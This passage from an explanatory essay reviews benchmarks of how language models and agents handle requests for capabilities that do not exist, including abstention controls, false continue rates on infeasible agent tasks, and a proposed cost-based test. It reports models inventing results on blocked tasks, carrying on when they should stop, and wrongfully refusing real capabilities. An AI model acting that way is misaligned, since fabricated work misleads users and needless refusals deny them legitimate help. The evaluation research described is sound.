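| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

In May 2026, Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the 100 prompts, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Its average score was 1.01 out of 2. By then the leaderboard had 156 entries. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

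The benchmark has no sensible prompts, so a model that answered "That makes no sense" to everything would get full marks. Nothing suggests that Claude does this, but we can't tell from the scores whether some of its lead comes from objecting more readily.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the grades confuse noticing nonsense with replying in a particular style. Its author analysed 8,000 published answers. A search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found that 6% of the answers with the lowest grade contained explicit signs that the model had noticed the nonsense. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term and then built a scoring system for it.

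This is hedged compliance, so a low grade seems right for capability requests. Judging answers by what the user takes away is defensible, even according to the critique. The distinction also explains little of the gap between companies, since moving those 6% of answers up to the middle grade raises OpenAI's average from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36.

The critique's points about length and judging are more troublesome. Claude's answers averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with about 3,900 for models with no known link to Claude. The judges had to decide whether the answer outweighed the objection, which made a long, helpful reply riskier. When reasoning made a model's answers longer, its score tended to fall, although the correlation was modest (−0.38). The GPT judge also scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges. Agreement among the three was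 just below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

### What controls reveal

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, show how much a test can miss without controls. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each in two versions. One included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both offered the option "I abstain from answering."

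| Model | Abstained, correct answer present | Abstained, correct answer absent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

If the test used only the second version, with the correct answer removed, Astra would look excellent and Claude Sonnet 5 respectable. But removing that answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average across the eight models, and by 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5. The increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

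A model should say when it doesn't know an obscure Arctic finding, so abstaining when the correct answer is present is not always a fault. Astra was right in 54% of the answers it gave, compared with 26% to 38% for the other models, so its caution seems to have helped somewhat. One weakness of the test is that models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

### Agents and missing tools

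An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search function or a payment service. If the payment service is missing, a request to pay a bill becomes a capability request that the agent cannot satisfy. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, found a way to produce such tasks automatically:

1. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks from four existing tests.
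2. For each task that all three completed, they listed the tools each model had used.
3. They took the tools that appeared on every list to be necessary and removed them.

This produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that more than 94% really were infeasible. In the others, the agent could presumably succeed by a route that none of the three models had taken.

Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and reply STOP if it was not. The false continue rate, the share of infeasible tasks on which a model carried on, ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Tasks with long chains of steps were the hardest. On one set of simulated customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a false continue rate of 99%.

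Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Turning on reasoning also helped. AbstentionBench seems to have found the opposite, but it compared models with different training, while Cheng and colleagues switched reasoning on and off. More reasoning may help a model even if the usual training for reasoning harms it.

Their main measures do not include how often an agent stops on a task it could have completed. An agent that always replied STOP would have a false continue rate of zero.

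### Recognizing, acting and holding firm

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, included both kinds of task. They started with feasible tasks on the command line and in a simulated shop, then changed each one so that something blocked it. In one blocked task, the agent must recover eleven records when only five ever existed. In some tasks, the obstacle appears only after the agent has started work.

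The evaluation separately measured how well the agent could recognize the obstacle, act on it, and keep or correct its judgement when somebody questioned it. To pass a blocked task, the agent had to identify the obstacle, avoid inventing a result, formally stop, and give the correct reason.

In the first command-line test, an agent running GPT-5.5 recognized the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks (84%) but passed only 26 (41%). Scoring recognition alone would have missed most of the failures. The researchers also had to check whether the model or the software around it had written the stop notice. In one condition, the software produced a valid notice in 53 of 64 tasks, and the model wrote none of them.

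An automated search for better instructions and control software raised the pass rate from 45% to 94% on the command-line tasks used for tuning, without changing the model. A similar search in the shop raised the rate from 42% to 61% on its tuning tasks. On new tasks, however, the rate stayed at 25%, and the agent's success on feasible tasks fell from 59% to 28%. A search that also rewarded success on feasible tasks kept that success rate at 59%, with no needless refusals. These are single runs on 32 tasks of each kind, so small differences mean little.

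The researchers also asked for the probability that each task was feasible and calculated an average Brier score, this time as a penalty, so lower is better. In the shop, the original agent scored 0.318, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. The version that had also practised on feasible tasks scored 0.233, only slightly better than always saying 50%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the agent's judgements held up by asking it to reconsider them. In the shop, 58% of wrong judgements became right and 2.5% of right ones became wrong. They subtract the second figure from the first, for a score of 55 points. This measure would suit capability requests too, since a model should be able to withdraw a mistaken objection without giving up a correct one.

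### A test for capability requests

A test for capability requests could combine these designs. It would pair each request for something missing with a matched control, as in the programming study by Dasu and colleagues, and cover four reasons a request can fail.

| Reason | Request | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | A lossless compressor that shrinks every file | One that shrinks most text files |
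| Not built | Measuring blood glucose with a Galaxy Watch alone | Measuring heart rate with it |
| Unlawful | A high-street bank account without proof of identity | One without a passport |
| Commercially implausible | Unlimited satellite calls for a dollar a month | Satellite calls billed by the minute |

Separate results for each reason a capability could not exist would show whether a model that does well on mathematics also does well on banking rules. Items about unlawful services should specify licensed providers, because unlicensed ones may well offer the service. Invented names like those in PHANTOMBENCH would be easy to add, but they should not make up most of the test, since real users tend to ask for features that sound natural.

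Software release notes are an easy source of test questions about features that don't exist. If a feature arrived in version 4 of a program, a tester can ask the model how to use it in version 3 and, as the control, in version 4. The two questions have almost the same wording, and the tester can check both answers against the company's own records.

Most controls in the table concern familiar things, so the test also needs real capabilities that are obscure or newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. Testers should report wrongful objections separately for each of these two groups, because an average dominated by familiar items such as heart-rate monitors would hide them.

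Like the training labels, every test item needs a date and a source, and someone should recheck it shortly before each run. Otherwise the test will eventually mark correct answers wrong, as AbstentionBench may have done with questions about recent changes.

Each model should be tested once without search and once with it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) did something similar with questions based on web pages newer than the models. The share of responses that denied the question's premise was 32% without retrieved documents and 14% with one round of retrieval. The pages contained answers to these questions, so most of the denials were presumably wrongful objections. A model's cutoff doesn't guarantee that it won't know the answer, since GPT-OSS 120B scored 20% without any documents even though its published cutoff was earlier than every page.

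In a third run, the tester could give the model the right page. If the model succeeds there but fails with search, its problem is finding the page. If it fails in both, it is misreading or ignoring the evidence.

Judges should record separately whether an answer disputes the capability and whether it gives steps for using it. An answer that does both is hedged compliance and counts as a missed objection. Judges should not see the correct label when sorting answers or work for the company whose model is being tested. The tester should ask for the model's probability that the capability could exist in a separate conversation, because a prompt to look for false assumptions can change how the model answers.

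### Four measures

Let q be the model's stated probability that a capability does not exist, and let y be 1 if it really does not exist and 0 if it does. As before, M and W are the costs of missed and wrongful objections, and b is the base rate. The main measures are:

- Missed-objection rate: m = (missing capabilities that the model describes how to use) / (all missing capabilities)
- Wrongful-objection rate: w = (real capabilities that the model disputes) / (all real capabilities)
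- Brier score: the average of (q − y)² over all items
- Expected cost per request: C = b × m × M + (1 − b) × w × W

The ten results below are invented. The first five capabilities do not exist and the last five do.

| Request | y | q | Answer | (q − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor for every file | 1 | 0.9 | Objects | 0.01 |
| Bank account without ID | 1 | 0.8 | Objects | 0.04 |
| Satellite calls for a dollar a month | 1 | 0.7 | Objects | 0.09 |
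| Glucose reading from the watch | 1 | 0.4 | Gives steps | 0.36 |
| Nonexistent software package | 1 | 0.1 | Gives steps | 0.81 |
| Compressor for most text files | 0 | 0.1 | Gives steps | 0.01 |
| Bank account without a passport | 0 | 0.1 | Gives steps | 0.01 |
| Satellite calls by the minute | 0 | 0.1 | Gives steps | 0.01 |
| Heart rate from the watch | 0 | 0 | Gives steps | 0 |
| Package released last month | 0 | 0.6 | Objects | 0.36 |

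The model missed two of the five objections it should have raised, so m = 40%. It disputed one of the five real capabilities, so w = 20%. The squared errors add up to 1.70, which gives a Brier score of 0.17. Nearly half of the 1.70 comes from the nonexistent package, which the model was almost sure was real.

With M = 4, W = 1 and the rough 13% base rate from chatbot conversations, the expected loss per request is 0.13 × 0.4 × 4 + 0.87 × 0.2 × 1, which is about 0.38. The next table compares this with three alternatives. In the last column, the model follows its own estimates and objects whenever q is above the 20% threshold.

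| Base rate (b) | Model as tested | Never objects | Always objects | Follows its own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 13% | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This model does more harm than one that never objects if 3% of requested capabilities don't exist, and more harm than one that always objects if 50% don't. A test with equal numbers of real and missing capabilities can therefore favour objecting to every request, unless testers adjust the results to a realistic share of missing capabilities. Nobody has measured that share, so testers should report the harm at several possible values.

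The last column separates the model's judgment from its action, as the agent study did. The model put the chance that the watch could not measure glucose at 40%, twice the threshold, and still gave instructions. If it had acted on that estimate, the loss at the 13% base rate would have fallen from 0.38 to 0.28. Acting on its estimate would not have helped with the nonexistent package, because that estimate was wrong.

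The loss formula leaves out answers such as "I know of no such feature" and "If it exists, the help pages will describe it." If these answers carry no loss, a model could get a perfect score by never committing itself. Even with the earlier illustrative losses for a conditional answer, 0.2 for a real feature and 0.8 for a missing one, a model that always answered conditionally would average a loss of about 0.28 when 13% of the requested features are missing. Testers should therefore also report how often a model gives correct instructions for features that exist.

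Ten items are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a model. One wrongful objection in five is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 62%. To measure a missed-objection rate near 40% to within 5 points, a tester would need to include about 370 missing capabilities. A good model's wrongful-objection rate might be only 2%, and measuring that to within 1 point would take about 750 real capabilities.
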